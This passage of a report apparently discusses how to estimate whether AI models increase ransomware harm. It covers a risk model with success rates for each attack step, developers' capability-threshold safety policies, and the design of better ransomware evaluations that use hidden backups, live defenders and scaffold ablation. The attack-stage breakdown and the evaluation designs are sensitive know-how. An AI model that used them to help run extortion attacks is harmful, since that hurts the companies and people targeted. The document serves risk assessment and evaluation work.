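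Testers could still measure costs despite this objection, by using criminal prices instead. Thinking in terms of costs also helps explain the Aur0ra case, in which the agents did laborious work that the group's members would otherwise have done by hand. It is harder to convert a puzzle score into a saving. Rodriguez and colleagues chart which stages might become cheaper, but nobody can work out how many hours a criminal would save from the fact that a model solved 11 puzzles out of 50.

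### From a benchmark score to a ransom payment

Murray and colleagues try to connect test scores to the harm itself. They built models of nine kinds of attack, two of them ransomware, and estimated the yearly losses from each by multiplying the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then asked how each of these quantities would change if criminals had an AI system with a given score on one of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) or BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

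The most detailed example concerns double extortion against companies with 75 to 250 employees, before AI makes any difference. Murray and colleagues consider it most likely that about ten groups make such attacks by exploiting weaknesses in internet-facing systems, with 200 attempts a year each. They also estimate the attackers' chance of success at each step, given success at the one before:

| Step | Most likely chance of success |
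|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files and removing backups | 80% |
| Receiving a ransom | 30% |

Multiplying the first nine figures gives about 6.4%, and including the last gives 1.9%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore collect about 38 ransoms a year. This is only a rough calculation, because the researchers work with a range for each figure and elsewhere put the chance of technical success at about 10%. But it shows how much each step matters:

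| Change | Ransoms per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 38 |
| Encryption and backup removal always succeed | 48 |
| Breaking in always succeeds | 64 |
| Malicious code always runs | 77 |
| Each group makes twice as many attempts | 77 |

On these estimates, an AI system that always succeeded at encryption and backup removal would increase the number of ransoms by a quarter. A system that was no better than people at any step, but let each group attack twice as often, would double the number. A proxy that scores only encryption would not measure this second increase. The INC/Lynx group reportedly uses AI to attack more often.

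The estimated effects of AI are much less certain. No data connect Cybench scores to the success of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, all of them on this one ransomware model. One gave an estimate a third of the figure for attacks without AI. Another gave the same answer regardless of the difficulty of the tasks the AI system could complete.

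For the other eight models, a language model simulated the experts, using five invented professional backgrounds. In the one case where Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts, the humans predicted far larger increases in total losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. Some of the simulated results are also odd. In the model for ransomware against large companies, for example, the AI of October 2025 *reduced* expected losses. The researchers say this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the simulated experts gave unrealistically narrow ranges.

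Other assumptions bias the results in different directions. In the models, criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system, which overstates the risk if safeguards work. The models also largely leave out improvements in defence. But treating each step as a plain success or failure hides differences in quality, and neither benchmark tests skills such as deceiving employees. The simulated experts predicted that AI would barely affect whether victims pay, because that depends mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. This is plausible and fits the models of ransom negotiation, but predictions from a language model are weak evidence for it.

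Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks a model's success on a proxy is alarming has to say which of the figures it would change, and by how much.

### Developers' thresholds

AI developers mostly rely on a simpler approach, typically a safety policy that sets a capability level and requires stronger safeguards if tests show the model has reached it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all such published policies include a trigger for cyberattacks. It adds that the policies' real-world effectiveness is largely untested and that developers might not follow them under pressure.

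A policy based on capability thresholds relies on two assumptions, that tests can detect the dangerous ability and that the ability is a reasonable guide to the danger. Murray and colleagues object to the second. Because such a policy never measures the risk itself, the developer can't know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Testing each ability separately also leaves out how abilities combine and what the attacker and the victim do.

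The choice of ability matters too. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, concerns unknown flaws and new kinds of attack on hardened targets. JadePuffer involved neither; Clark notes that its main attack used years-old weaknesses in neglected equipment and that none of its techniques was new. A model could therefore help extort poorly protected companies while remaining well below that level.

Thresholds do have the practical advantage that a score is available before release, when a developer has to decide on safeguards and nobody has data on losses. If a model passes a flawed proxy and the developer adds safeguards the model did not need, the result is some delay and inconvenience. A test that overstates ability is therefore acceptable for that decision.

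Treating a model's failure on the test as permission to release it with fewer safeguards is risky. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, since it may reflect a poor scaffold, a refusal or a small budget. Before relying on a failure, the developer should show that the tester made a serious effort to get the model to succeed. This is especially important for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

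### What a better proxy would score

A more informative ransomware test would begin by checking whether the files can be recovered, as in the example of the 20 canary files. The AI system should have to create the key, store it and retrieve it after the attack. JadePuffer's first attack would have scored close to zero on such a test.

The test should score backups separately. The tester could put one copy of the data on the network, one in a cloud account and one on a disconnected drive, without telling the AI system about them. Afterwards, the tester would try to rebuild the company's records from the copies that survived. Backups do not protect against a leak, so the test should also record what data left the network.

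A test should also include defenders who respond, preferably people who can investigate an alarm and isolate a machine. It should measure how much the AI system encrypts or steals before the defenders stop it, and whether the company can still operate afterwards. Human teams are expensive and vary in skill, so AI defenders may be the only affordable way to run many repetitions. A few runs against people would show whether the AI defenders are a reasonable substitute.

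Testers should report how much of the work the scaffold did. Listing everything they supplied would help, but rerunning the test with parts of the scaffold removed would be better. If the success rate falls from 90% to 20% when the model has to plan the order of the attack itself, most of the planning ability was in the human-written scaffold. A criminal could write a similar scaffold, so the 90% figure still matters, but it measures the model and the scaffold together.

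Finally, a test should measure the **gain over a person with ordinary tools**. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* calls this *marginal risk*, the amount a model adds to what people can already do. Testers could randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups, one with standard hacking tools and one with the same tools plus the AI system, and ask both to attack the same cyber range. Both groups should receive a ready-made encryption program, because real criminals can rent one. An AI system that only helped by writing such a program would then show almost no gain.

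The comparison should include time as well as success. Suppose that 80% of each group completes the attack, but people without AI take 40 hours and people with it take 10. The success rates are the same, but a criminal group using AI could make four times as many attempts with the same staff. Murray and colleagues would ideally like controlled comparisons of this kind, but they point out that these are expensive, sometimes impractical and limited to existing AI systems. A developer would also have to repeat the study as models improve, because one model's result is weak evidence of how much its successor would help.
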